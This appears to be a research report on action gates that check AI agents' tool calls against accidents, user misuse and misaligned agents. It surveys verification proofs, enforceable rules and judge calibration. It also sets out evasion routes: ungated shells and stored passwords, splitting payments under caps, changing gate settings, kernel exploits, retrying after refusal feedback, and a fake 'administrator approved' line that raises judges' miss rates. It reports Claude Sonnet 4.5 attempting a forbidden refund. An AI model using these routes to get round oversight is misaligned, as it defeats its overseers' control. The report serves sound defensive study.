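# How per-action gating fares against accidents, user misuse and misaligned agents

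## What is an action gate, and which three threats must it meet?

An action gate is software that checks what an AI agent proposes to do, then allows the action, blocks it or passes it to a person to decide. An agent here is a language model that acts through tools, for example by running commands, sending email or moving money. Developers use gates because they cannot yet verify that the model will behave well in every situation. How much a gate protects depends on which of three threats it faces: an agent that makes an honest error, a user who directs the agent to do harm, or an agent that pursues goals nobody intended. Against any of them, the gate helps only if the harm requires an action that the gate checks.

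### From tool call to gate

A language model only produces text. To let it act, a developer gives it a list of tools, each with a name and some fields to fill in. When the model writes a request in the agreed format (a tool call), ordinary software around the model carries it out and feeds the result back as more text. If the request is to send an email, that software sends it, so the point where the request arrives is a natural place for a check.

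*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) splits the process into three steps. The model proposes an action from a fixed vocabulary, a checker that contains no language model decides whether the rules permit it, and a trusted adapter turns a permitted proposal into a real tool call. *AgentBouncer* (2026) applies the same idea to the requests that a tool makes to the operating system while it runs. It evaluates each request before the system executes it, so a denied operation never takes effect. Checking before execution matters because software that reads the logs afterwards can raise an alarm about a bank transfer only after the money has left.

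Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, formally defines a gate as a function with three inputs: the history of actions that have already taken effect, the proposed action, and any scores from classifiers that judge what the action means. The function allows the action, blocks it or substitutes another. Many such systems now exist. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) lists a group of them, including Progent, which tests the name and arguments of every tool call against symbolic rules.

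### Why check the action, and why only some actions

The argument for gating starts from the premise that nobody can verify that a model is safe. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that testers can find faults in a model but cannot show that none remain. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months before release, and users got around its safeguards within a day. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, object to every method that works on the model itself, from safety training to reading its written reasoning, because each relies on some property of learned behaviour that nobody can prove. They prefer the approach of nuclear engineers, who design control rods to drop by gravity when active control fails, whatever the cause.

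Checking every action has a drawback, though. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default asks its user for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of these prompts and over time stop looking closely at what they approve. Auto mode hands most approvals to a classifier. File reads and searches run unchecked, and so do edits inside the project folder, because the user can review them later through version control. Shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services go to the classifier.

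That leaves the gate with high-stakes actions, whose harm would be large and hard to undo. Moon and Varshney list irreversible payments, destruction of files, changes to databases, theft of data or of the model's own weights, and tampering with monitoring. Each requires the agent to act on something outside itself. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds a practical reason to be selective. Formal methods cannot remove all risk, but securing only the parts of a system that can be formally defined still leaves an agent fewer ways to exploit it. A spending limit is easy to define, unlike truthfulness, which Moon and Varshney leave outside their scope.

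The weak point of selective gating is that someone has to decide beforehand which actions are dangerous, and a general-purpose action such as "run this script" can do almost anything. Anthropic found that many users had granted blanket permission for such commands. Auto mode drops those permissions because the commands most able to cause damage would otherwise never reach the classifier. Anthropic concedes that any list of these commands will be incomplete.

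### Guaranteed safe AI, reduced to one action

Gating is related to a much more ambitious programme called guaranteed safe AI. Dalrymple and colleagues proposed that developers of safety-critical systems should provide a quantitative guarantee of safety, built from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces either a proof that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it fails to. The AI itself may remain a black box if its outputs pass the verifier before they take effect.

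For a general assistant, the full programme is enormous because the world model has to cover every future effect that bears on the specification, including people's reactions. A gate that checks one action at a time needs far less. Its world model is a record of the current state, such as the total sent to a recipient today, and a description of how each tool changes that state, such as a transfer adding to the total. The specification is a list of rules, and the verifier is a check that runs once per call. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) follows this design almost literally. It gives an automated solver a single formula that combines the current state, the proposed action and a set of safety axioms, and takes a solution as proof that the action is consistent with the axioms. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves note that shorter outputs are easier to verify. The drawback is that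 the gate loses foresight, since a record of a payment doesn't show what the recipient will do with it.

### Who is the adversary?

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) sorts the dangers of AI by who, if anyone, means harm. It does so because defences against a bad human differ from those against a bad AI.

Mistakes involve no adversary, and the system does not know that its output will lead to harm. For example, an agent running a power grid might overload a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) call these accidents in *Taking a responsible path to AGI*. In misuse, the adversary is the user, who instructs the system to do harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the adversary is the AI, which knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. Shah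 and colleagues use "knowingly" broadly. The reason for the harm must lie in the system or its training, where the system could in principle predict it, even if it could not put it into words. A joke about death told to a user who happens to be at a funeral is a mistake, because the missing fact was outside the system and its training. They also name a fourth area, structural risks, which arise among many parties and by definition would not have been prevented by any control on a single system.

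Anthropic instead lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. It separates plain mistakes, such as mistaking a shared resource for a test copy, from overeager behaviour, where the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve, for example by using a password it happened to find. This report counts both as honest error, because in both the agent is trying to do what its user wants. Overeager behaviour can be hard to tell apart from misalignment. Dragan and colleagues give as an example of misalignment an agent that is asked for cinema tickets and hacks the ticketing system to take occupied seats. But the user did want tickets, and the agent exceeded its authority only in how it got them, so judged by its aim it is overeager rather than misaligned in the narrower sense of having goals of its own.

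Prompt injection, also on Anthropic's list, fits none of the three threats. An outsider plants instructions in a web page, file or email that the agent reads, and the agent follows them. The user is honest and the agent has no goals of its own, so only the outsider is hostile. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) argues that once a model has read untrusted content, its tool calls are no longer evidence that anyone authorised the action, so something outside the model has to check for authorisation.

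The categories mix in practice. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it steal its own weights.

### One transfer, proposed three times

Ray uses one simple example for the whole comparison. An assistant handles email and payments through two tools, `send_email(to, body)` and `transfer(to, amount)`, under three rules.

1. It never emails private data to a recipient who is not on an approved list.
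2. Its transfers to any one recipient never exceed a fixed cap in a day.
3. After the user revokes its access, it sends nothing further.

The cap is an exact rule, which means a program can check it from the action's fields and recorded state. The gate keeps a running total for each recipient *k* and day *w*, and allows a transfer of amount *v* only if spent(*k*, *w*) + *v* ≤ *c*, where *c* is the cap. The date comes from a clock that the agent cannot set. Revocation is also an exact rule. The rule on private data is a judged rule, because a fallible reader, human or machine, has to decide whether a text contains private data.

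Suppose a small firm's bookkeeper uses this assistant with a cap of 5,000 euros, and the assistant proposes to transfer 40,000 euros to the company that hosts the firm's website. Losing that sum would ruin the firm. The assistant may have misread an invoice for 400.00. The bookkeeper may have ordered the payment because he and the owner of the hosting company plan to split the money. Or the assistant may be misaligned and trying to prepay for servers on which to run copies of itself. In all three cases, the gate receives the same call, with the same recipient and amount, and blocks it.

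Gating is attractive largely because it does not depend on the motive behind an action. In a worked example from *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), a travel agent's AI tries to book a hotel that pays the AI's owner a commission, and later tries to send a client's passport to an address planted in an email. The gate refuses the booking because no qualifying rating is on record, and the email because the address is not the approved consulate's, without detecting the self-interest or the injection. Anthropic likewise writes that its defence applies "regardless of which threat produced the action".

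If the cap had been 50,000 euros, the gate would have let all three transfers through, again without distinguishing between them. Some gates check more than the call itself. Anthropic's classifier also reads the user's messages, which should help it notice a large payment that nobody requested. But if the bookkeeper is the thief, his messages contain the request, so the payment would not appear unrequested.

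### The chokepoint assumption

The discussion so far assumes that the ruinous payment reaches the gate as a `transfer` call. This is an instance of the chokepoint assumption, which says that every route to the serious harm passes through an action that the gate checks and cannot be made to skip. Security engineers have a related principle called complete mediation. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) states it as a requirement that every route with side effects reach the shared gate before execution. Moon and Varshney make a similar assumption, which they call effect exclusivity, that every externally visible effect available to the agent goes through the checked interface. Published proofs about gates depend on conditions like these.

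The chokepoint assumption demands more than complete mediation of tool calls, because it requires every harm, not just every call, to pass through the gate. The assistant might tell the bookkeeper that the hosting company is owed 40,000 euros, and he might believe it and pay through the bank's website. The money would then be gone even though no call had evaded the gate.

Three properties of a gate therefore need separate examination. The first is coverage, the extent to which the routes to a harm pass through the gate. The test of *CONTINUITY* (2026), a system that requires a signed permit for protected actions, included a direct alternate path as a control, and the forbidden effect occurred even though every check on the normal path worked correctly. The bookkeeper's assistant would have such a path if it could also run shell commands and had found the bank password. Ciliberto and colleagues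 close such paths by running the agent in a sandbox whose only network route, if the contract permits one, is to its model provider, and by keeping the credentials with the gate.

Recognition is the gate's ability to tell a harmful action from a permitted one. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and the false-block rate is the share of harmless actions it stops. *Kairos* (2026) explains why both kinds of error persist. Whether an action is authorised often depends on where its contents came from, which a monitor can only approximate, and on intentions that nobody can specify in advance. Exact rules can also fail to catch harm, since a gate that applies a transfer cap correctly will still allow a fraudulent transfer of 4,900 euros that falls under the cap.

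Gate ownership concerns who can change the rules, switch the gate off or choose a system without one. Claude Code's users can adjust what Anthropic's classifier blocks, and a separate setting turns off permission prompts. This is reasonable when the gate is meant to protect the user. A default rule stops the agent from changing its own permission settings, but no default rule stops the user from changing them. Ciliberto and colleagues design for parties who distrust each other. Both parties inspect the gate's software before they sign, and a third party can run it. In the small firm, the question is whether the bookkeeper or the owner sets the cap.

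## What can a gate guarantee without trusting the agent?

A gate can guarantee that it will never carry out an action its rule forbids, whichever agent requests it. Developers can prove this mathematically because the gate, unlike the model, is ordinary software. But the proof protects people only if the agent has no other way to act and software can check the rule before the action takes effect. Moon and Varshney give such a proof using their method, containment verification. Ray works out which rules a gate can enforce.

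### Treating the model as a source of arbitrary actions

Testing a gate with a particular model shows only what happened on the inputs the testers tried. Moon and Varshney instead make no assumptions about which actions the model will choose. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in tool for checking proofs about programs, they represent the model as a procedure with no body. Its declared output type, `Action`, lists the kinds of action the gate accepts and the fields of each. Dafny has no other information about the procedure, so any proof has to cover every possible value of that type at every step. In software verification, this is called "havoc".

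Dafny then accepts the gate as safe only if no value could make it break the policy. A more intelligent model still can't make the gate break the policy, because any plan reaches the gate as a sequence of `Action` values and the proof covers every sequence. The proof also covers a random model, because each run produces such a sequence.

The guarantee depends partly on the declared type. A transfer by the bookkeeper's assistant has a recipient and an amount, and the amount should never be negative. If the type allowed negative amounts, an agent could propose a transfer of −40,000 euros, which would lower the day's running total and make room under the cap for a real payment of that size. The gate would still have followed its rule. The proof doesn't cover the software that turns the model's text into an `Action`, so Moon and Varshney have to trust it to pass on only values of the right type.

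### The soundness theorem

At each step *i*, the gate is in a state *s*ᵢ, such as the totals paid out so far, and the model supplies an action *a*ᵢ. The gate then emits an event *e*ᵢ, which is whatever happens in the outside world, and moves to the state *s*ᵢ₊₁. If the gate refuses the action, the event is that nothing happens. A policy Π(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ, *e*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ₊₁) is a condition that is either true or false at each step.

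The theorem relates two descriptions of the gate. One is a short abstract model *M* with a policy Π′. The other is a detailed model *I* of how the software operates, with the policy Π that the developer cares about. There are two assumptions:

1. Abstract safety: for every possible sequence of actions *a*₀, *a*₁, *a*₂, …, each step of *M* satisfies Π′.
2. Refinement: *I* and *M* start in matching states. Whenever *I* takes a step from a matching state, *M* can take a step with the same action, a matching event and a matching state afterwards. If that step of *M* satisfies Π′, then the step of *I* satisfies Π.

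It follows that Π(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ, *e*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ₊₁) holds at every step *i* ≥ 0 of *I*, for any model at all.

Any model that runs against *I* produces some sequence of actions. By refinement, *M* has a run that matches it step by step on exactly the same actions. Abstract safety holds for every sequence, so each step of *M* satisfies Π′, and by refinement the result also holds for *I*. The proof doesn't depend on why the model chose its actions.

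Checking abstract safety for the transfer cap takes two cases. If a transfer fits under the cap, the payment goes out and the new total is still within the cap. If it does not fit, no payment goes out and the total stays the same. Every proposed transfer is one of these cases, so no sequence of transfers can break the cap.

The theorem applies to events in a model of the gate. A corollary extends it to the deployed system, where every externally visible effect of the running software complies with Π if every such effect corresponds to an event in *I*.

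### The PocketFlow proof

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a minimal framework for building agents. A developer lays out the agent's work as a graph, and the action chosen at each node determines which edge the program follows next. They verified the loop that moves through this graph, with an interface of four action types. Their policy allows the agent to read files only inside a configured workspace folder, call only tools on an allowlist, and take at most a fixed number of steps.

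They then compiled the verified program to Python and gave it a mix of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. To their knowledge, this is the first deductive verification of an agent framework. They leave larger frameworks such as LangChain to future work.

Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, and Dafny checked the proof for each path through the graph in at most 2.5 seconds. This automation removes much of the manual labour that has kept formal verification rare. Verified software can also check rules at a much larger scale than in PocketFlow. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* describes how Amazon Web Services spent four years rebuilding its authorisation engine in Dafny. The engine decides whether requests to Amazon's cloud may proceed, a billion times per second.

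The PocketFlow policy is crude. It tests whether a tool is on the allowlist, so if `transfer` were on the list, the policy would permit a transfer of any amount. A transfer cap would need its own rule and proof. The workspace, allowlist and step limit are settings, and the theorem holds for any values of them, so the proof remains valid even if somebody adds a dangerous tool to the allowlist.

### How a proved gate can still fail

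Moon and Varshney identify three sources of failure in a deployed system. A failed refinement proof is the mildest, because Dafny rejects it and the developer finds out before anyone relies on the gate.

Worse, an effect may bypass the interface. The corollary assumes effect exclusivity, which means that every effect goes through the interface and appears in the model as an event. This is the formal name for full coverage of the agent's own actions. The proof does not establish this assumption, which covers the whole computer. Direct network access, a stray Python call or an operating system bug breaks it. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend running the verified gate inside a sandbox, which confines the agent's process at the operating system level.

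Sandboxes depend on software that nobody has proved correct, though. In April 2026 researchers disclosed Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that let an ordinary program gain higher privileges and had gone unnoticed for nearly a decade. An agent that exploited such a flaw could bypass a gate even if the gate's proof were flawless. Effect exclusivity is therefore the condition that most needs independent evidence.

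A general shell causes a different problem, because the agent does not have to evade the gate. Suppose the allowlist for the bookkeeper's assistant also includes `run_shell(command)`. The assistant writes a short script that logs in to the bank and pays 40,000 euros, and the gate lets it through as a permitted shell command. The gate's model has an event for running a command but none for the payment that the command causes, so the transfer cap never applies. The gate then guarantees only that the agent used permitted tools, which is what Moon and Varshney mean when they write that a generic shell "collapses the guarantee onto the primitive".

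The remedy is to offer the agent fewer and narrower actions. If its only financial action is `transfer`, with a recipient and an amount, the gate has only two fields to check. But these limits make the agent less useful, since a coding agent without a shell can do little of what its users want.

Finally, the policy may omit something that matters. For example, the lemma that Moon and Varshney print tests whether a file's path starts with the workspace folder. If the test simply compares text, as its name `StartsWith` suggests, then `/work/../private` passes for a workspace called `/work`, although the two dots lead out of the folder. Other software may well resolve such paths before the check, but the proof would hold even if it didn't.

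One of their own experiments produced an even weaker rule, which restricted nothing. The second program they verified retrieves documents and may read only those on an approved list. The template for the safety rules had a field for tool calls but none for documents. When the language model that wrote the specification could see the program's code, it left the tool-call field empty, so the rule "every recorded tool call is on the allowlist" was true because no tool calls were recorded. Dafny accepted the proof, and the specification passed three further checks meant to catch worthless specifications. When the language model could not see the code, it used the tool-call field for documents, and the rule did restrict something.

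It is generally hard to write down what people want. The analyser in *AI Agents with Formal Security Guarantees*, an earlier system, guarantees that an approved action breaks none of the policy's rules, but not that the policy has the right rules. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and concluded that specification is the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from plain English into a formal planning language had the right meaning. However, Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for most of the field's main claims as very uncertain. Some critics doubt the whole approach because, as *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* puts it, proofs concern fully specified systems and the real world is messy. This is a small worry for a cap on transfers, but it grows as rules have to capture more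 of what people mean by harm.

### Which rules a gate can enforce

Even a perfectly written rule may be impossible for any gate to enforce. Ray starts by requiring a gate to be both sound and transparent. A gate is sound if the actions it lets through never break the rule, whatever the agent proposes. It is transparent if it never blocks or alters any action of an agent that complies. Soundness alone is too easy to achieve, since a gate that blocks everything is sound.

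His theorem is that a gate can meet both requirements exactly when two conditions hold:

1. The rule is a safety property, which means that every violation shows after finitely many actions. In symbols, if an infinite sequence *x* breaks the rule, there is some *n* such that every continuation of the first *n* actions of *x* also breaks it.
2. The gate can recognise which finite histories are still acceptable, using the memory it has. In Ray's model this memory consists of a finite set of internal states, a fixed number of stored values and counters, including one for each recipient or other key.

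One direction of the proof constructs a gate that keeps the history in memory and refuses any action that would make the history unacceptable. For the other direction, suppose a rule is not a safety property. Then some sequence breaks the rule, even though every finite initial part of it could still continue in a compliant way. A transparent gate has to allow each action in turn, because the agent may still be complying at that point. It therefore allows the entire sequence, so it is not sound.

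The daily cap meets both conditions. Suppose the assistant has sent 3,000 euros to the hosting company this morning, under a cap of 5,000. A second transfer of 2,000 would bring the total to 5,000, so the gate allows it. A second transfer of 2,500 would instead bring the total to 5,500, and no later action could undo the violation, so the gate blocks it. The running totals fit in the gate's memory as counters. Revocation needs even less memory, since the gate only has to record whether it has happened.

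The rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment is not a safety property, because no finite history can show a violation. Even if no confirmation has arrived a year after the assistant pays, one may still come. The gate, however, has to decide on the payment when the agent proposes it. If it blocks the payment, it may stop an agent that would have paid and then confirmed. If it allows the payment and no confirmation follows, the money has gone. A system that could hold the payment back until the confirmation arrives could enforce the rule, but Ray's gate cannot delay actions. Letting the gate substitute a different action or decide at random does not help.

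In practice, the solution is often to change the rule to one the gate can enforce. "No payment without a prior confirmation" is a safety property, since the gate can detect any violation as soon as the agent proposes the payment. "No second payment until the first has been confirmed" is also a safety property, and it limits the damage to one unconfirmed payment.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that enforces rules of this kind. In a simulated online shop, the agent must identify a customer before it opens an order, and it may send a refund only to the original payment method or a gift card. Agent-C checks each proposed call against the history of calls and the shop's records, and makes the model generate another if the call breaks a rule.

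In one test, a malicious customer demanded a refund to a PayPal account instead of the credit card he had paid with, and threatened to complain if the agent refused. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send the money to PayPal, even though its instructions contained the refund rule. With Agent-C in place, the agent refused and passed the case to a human. Across the benchmarks, Agent-C raised compliance with the tool-use rules from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The 100% is expected, because Agent-C enforces those rules by design. Both models also completed slightly more tasks, which is more encouraging because blocking actions could easily have reduced the number completed.

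The shop's exact rules also leave gaps. Agent-C treats a customer as identified once an email address matches the account that owns the order, so anyone who knows that email address can pass the check. The refund rule, as Kamath and colleagues print it, accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card", but the shop's written policy requires an existing gift card. Unless the refund tool enforces that requirement itself, a refund to a stranger's gift card would count as compliant.

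Developers would like a program that warns them when a rule can never block anything, as in the document example. Ray proves that no program can do this for every rule in a language with two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero. If counters can only go up and are compared only with fixed numbers, a program can always find the answer, although it may take a long time. Caps and revocation can be written in this simpler language, which is a good reason to keep exact rules simple.

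### Judged rules and the limit on their accuracy

The rule against emailing private data is also a safety property, because a violation can be identified as soon as the assistant proposes the email. Ray's theorem therefore applies, but only if a judge correctly determines whether the text contains private data. This judge, usually another language model, is sometimes wrong.

Ray shows that the information available to the judge limits how well any gate can do. Call this information *I* (no longer the detailed model of the gate), and let *β* be the highest miss rate the developer will accept. Then roc(*β*) is the lowest false-block rate that any rule based on *I* can achieve while keeping the miss rate at or below *β*. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, the best rule divides the likelihood of *I* if the action were harmful by its likelihood if the action were harmless,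 and blocks when this ratio is high.

Suppose, for illustration, that a judge sorts emails into three groups.

| What the judge sees | Share of harmful emails | Share of harmless emails |
|---|---|---|
| Clear signs of private data | 60% | 1% |
| Doubtful signs | 30% | 19% |
| No signs | 10% | 80% |

If the gate blocks only emails with clear signs of harm, it misses 40% of harmful emails and blocks 1% of harmless ones. If it also blocks the doubtful emails, it misses 10% of harmful emails and blocks 20% of harmless ones. Blocking a random half of the doubtful emails misses 25% of harmful emails and blocks 10.5% of harmless ones. To miss none, the gate has to block everything. No other threshold or combination of judges can improve on these trade-offs with the same information.

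Telling a judge where an instruction came from can help it spot unauthorised calls. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of tool calls. Both calls in a pair had the same action and instruction, but in one the instruction came from the user and in the other it came from a tool's output, where an attacker could have planted it. A judge that sees only the action can only guess which call is unauthorised. When Ray showed three judges the source, only the largest made good use of it. That judge, with 7 billion parameters, rated the unauthorised call as more suspicious in 96.7% of pairs, counting ties as half. A judge with 3 billion parameters managed 56.1%, and one with half a billion stayed at 50%, the same as guessing.

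A judged rule can still come with a statistical guarantee. The developer collects examples of known violations and sets the threshold so that the expected miss rate stays below a target. The guarantee holds if later violations resemble the examples, and a gate can always meet it by blocking everything. Ray tried this with 23 judges on 132 short instructions, 35 of them harmful, and every judge had to block everything to meet a 5% target. This reflects the small sample more than the judges. Each half of the data contained at most 18 harmful items, and the usual correction for a sample of *n* adds 1/(*n* + 1) to the estimated miss rate. The correction alone was therefore at least 5.3%, which exceeds the target even for a judge that missed nothing. At a target of 10%, Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, missed 1% of harmful instructions and blocked 78% of harmless ones.

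Small miss rates also add up. If an agent proposes *H* harmful actions and the gate misses each independently with probability *β*, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − (1 − *β*)^*H*. With a miss rate of 1% and a hundred harmful actions, this is 63%. An agent that makes occasional mistakes might propose only one harmful action in a thousand, and the chance over a hundred of its actions is then about 0.1%. The same gate is therefore far safer with an agent that rarely proposes harmful actions than with one that does so repeatedly.

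The calculation assumes that a blocked agent carries on as before, but it might give up or try something else, and a test without the gate cannot show which. Ray ran the same 389 tasks with and without a gate. An attack succeeded only without the gate in 34 tasks and only with it in 5.

For judged rules, the motive behind an action matters even when the gate checks every action. Motive affects how often the agent proposes harmful actions and what they look like, and an adversary may also shape what the judge reads.

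### What the motive can still change for an exact rule

None of this applies to an exact rule with full coverage. According to an abstract for a seminar on Moon and Varshney's work, the proof applies whether a system is "aligned, misaligned, or adversarial". For the small firm's cap of 5,000 euros, the same proof shows that `transfer` will not send 40,000 euros to one recipient in one day, whether the attempt results from a misread invoice, a dishonest bookkeeper or a misaligned assistant. The motive can matter only if it affects whether the proof's assumptions hold.

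One such thing is coverage. An assistant that misreads an invoice will probably use the tool it was given, because it has no reason to look for another way to pay. A misaligned assistant has a reason to look for a shell or a stored password. The bookkeeper may not need the assistant if he can log in to the bank himself, and effect exclusivity does not cover what he does there.

Users and misaligned agents can exploit the gaps in a rule deliberately, while accidents fall into them only by chance. The gate catches an invoice for 400.00 misread as 40,000 only because the error happens to put the amount far above the cap. Someone who knows the cap can stay within the rule by sending 5,000 euros a day for eight days, or 5,000 to each of eight recipients in one afternoon, because the cap applies to each recipient separately. A misaligned agent that has learned the cap could do the same. The firm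 could add a cap on the total paid to all recipients, which is also an exact rule, but it would have to set the total high enough for ordinary business and accept losses up to that amount.

The last difference is who can change the gate's settings. The theorem holds for any cap, so it still holds after someone raises the cap. An assistant that makes an honest mistake with an invoice doesn't change the cap. A misaligned assistant would need access to the settings to change it, which effect exclusivity rules out unless the interface itself provides that access. If the firm has put the bookkeeper in charge of the settings, he can raise the cap before he asks for the transfer.

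## Why can a gate that stops errors fail against an adversary?

A gate can stop most errors but almost no attacks. Errors are spread across all the routes to a harm, and most may occur on routes where the gate works well. An adversary looks for a route where the gate works badly and uses it every time. A gate's miss rate on errors is therefore a poor guide to how well it will stop someone trying to get past it.

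### Murphy's computer and Satan's computer

Security engineers have worked with this difference for decades. *Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) examines cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which computers identify each other and agree on keys. Designers make mistakes in these protocols even though one may take only two to five messages. A flaw in a three-message protocol by Denning and Sacco went unnoticed for twelve years, and a flaw in another three-message protocol, which Needham co-designed, lasted seventeen.

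Anderson and Needham blamed an opponent who can alter messages at will. Such an opponent turns the network into a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". They called this Satan's computer, in contrast to Murphy's, where things go wrong by accident. Schneier's *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson* (2001) similarly distinguishes reliable programs, which have to work despite random faults, from secure programs, which have to work despite an intelligent adversary who keeps trying to make them fail in the worst way.

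One of Anderson and Needham's examples resembles an action gate. A large British bank wanted its cash machines to work overnight, while its central computers were busy with other jobs. It therefore stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip, and the machine checked the typed PIN against it. The check stopped people who mistyped their PIN or picked up the wrong card. But nothing tied the PIN to the account number on the same strip, so thieves who could rewrite the account number on their own cards were able to withdraw other people's money with their own PINs. A random fault would hardly ever change a card in that way, so the bank could have watched honest customers make mistakes for years without discovering the flaw.

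### The average route and the worst route

Suppose that several routes lead to the same harm. Let *p*ᵢ be the share of harmful attempts that take route *i*, and let *m*ᵢ be the gate's miss rate on that route. A route that bypasses the gate altogether has *m*ᵢ = 1. Honest errors do not choose their route with the gate in mind, so they get through at the average rate:

Σ *p*ᵢ · *m*ᵢ

An adversary who can choose a route gets through at the highest *m*ᵢ among the routes it can find and use. The shares *p*ᵢ no longer matter, because the adversary can deliberately take a route that is rarely taken by error.

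Suppose the bookkeeper's assistant makes errors that could each lead to a ruinous payment. Gated routes carry 95% of these errors, and the gate misses 10% of those. The other 5% go through one ungated route, such as a stored bank password. In total, 14.5% of the errors get through (0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 100%). An adversary who can use the password gets through every time.

The firm can now either improve the gate or close the open route. Under the table's assumption, errors that used to take the open route will go through the gate once the firm closes that route.

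| Invented case | Errors that get through | Attempts that get through for an adversary who can use any open route |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 14.5% | 100% |
| Gate improved to miss only 1% | 5.95% | 100% |
| Open route closed, gate still misses 10% | 10% | 10% |

The better gate is the better investment against errors, but it achieves nothing against the adversary until the firm closes the open route. A firm that chose its defences by counting past accidents would spend its money in the wrong place if its real problem was theft.

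The adversary's success rate depends largely on which routes it can find. If it does not know about the password, it gets through only 10% of the time on a single attempt. Errors get through more often, because some take the open route by accident. If the adversary has an even chance of finding the password, its success rate is 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 10% = 55%.

The calculation also assumes that the gate is equally likely to miss every harmful action on a gated route, which may not be true. A miss rate of 10% could mean that the gate has a one-in-ten chance of missing any given harmful email, or that it always catches nine kinds of harmful email and always misses the tenth. Random errors get through equally often in both cases. But an adversary who learns about the tenth kind has in effect found another open route, which can't be seen from the average miss rate.

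### What happens after a refusal

An adversary can also try again. If the gate misses 10% of harmful actions and the adversary makes three independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%.

Repeated attempts may not be independent, which can make a retry either less or more likely to succeed. A judge that always gives the same score to the same input will block the same call all three times if it blocks it once, so the adversary's overall chance stays at 10% unless it changes something. Ray ran his judges at temperature 0, a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's output. But a refusal also gives the adversary information. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a gate written in the proof language Lean, sends the model feedback on a denied call so that the model can correct it. This should help an honest agent find a permitted way to do its job. An adversary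 could use the same feedback to work out why the call was blocked, which would make its second attempt more likely to succeed than its first.

Ray analyses a small hypothetical case in which retries cancel most of a gate's benefit. Out of 100 first proposals, 40 look suspicious, and 32 of those are harmful. The other 60 look harmless, but 12 of them are harmful too. Without a gate, all 44 harmful actions would take effect. A gate that blocks whatever looks suspicious stops 32 of them, but each blocked agent then makes a second proposal, which always looks harmless. The gate allows all 40 second proposals, 24 of which are harmful. Together with the 12 harmful first proposals it allowed, 36 harmful actions take effect, only 8 fewer than without the gate.

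A gate that kept a record of its earlier refusals could also block the second proposal after a suspicious first one. Only 12 harmful actions would then get through, but the gate would block 16 more harmless proposals.

In Ray's tests with real agents, successful attacks fell clearly when the gate blocked most of the agents' calls. With a more permissive gate, 29 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 22 succeeded only with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

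### When someone can alter what the judge reads

The statistical guarantee for a judged rule no longer holds if later violations stop resembling the examples used to calibrate its threshold, and an adversary has a strong incentive to make them different. Ray's theorem bounds how much the risk can then increase.

In the theorem, the adversary knows how the judge scores actions and where the threshold lies. It may change the text the judge reads by up to a budget *ρ*, for example by inserting at most *ρ* tokens (words or parts of words) into a tool's output. The action and its effect stay the same. Let *η̄*(*ρ*) be the largest increase in the miss rate that such changes can cause at any threshold. If the developer has calibrated the gate so that the probability of harm over *H* steps is at most *δ*, then under attack

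P(harm) ≤ min{1, *δ* + *H* · *η̄*(*ρ*)}.

Calibration keeps the expected miss rate at each step at or below *δ*/*H*, and the adversary can add at most *η̄*(*ρ*) to it. The probability of harm over all *H* steps is at most the sum of the probabilities at each step, so it is at most *H*(*δ*/*H* + *η̄*(*ρ*)) = *δ* + *H* · *η̄*(*ρ*).

Suppose the target is 5% over ten steps. If the adversary can raise the per-step miss rate by 2 percentage points, the bound rises from 5% to 25%. If it can raise the rate by 10 points, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. The gate may still work, but the calibration is no longer a reason to believe it does.

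Ray's repair is to calibrate to the stricter target *δ*/*H* − *η̄*(*ρ*) at each step. In the example, *δ*/*H* is 0.5%, so the repair requires proof that no change within the budget can raise the miss rate by even half a percentage point.

Ray measured much larger increases. He took 35 harmful instructions from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection, and added to each a short line claiming that an administrator had already approved it. With the threshold fixed, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of eleven judges. Gemma-2-9B went from missing 23% of the instructions to 80%, and Amazon's Nova Pro went from 11% to 71%. The results for the other three judges were inconclusive. Two were Claude models, which missed fewer instructions with the line than without it, perhaps because the claim looked suspicious.

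Ray tested one line at one threshold and does not claim that every calibrated gate would fail. But the worst line would be at least as effective as the one he chose. If increases of this size carry over to real tool calls, the repair is impossible for most of these judges at any target a developer would want.

A misread invoice does not normally come with a false claim of approval, so a gate calibrated on ordinary errors may work well against them. Exact rules, such as a transfer cap, avoid the problem of false claims because no wording in an email changes what they check.

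### Harm spread over permitted steps

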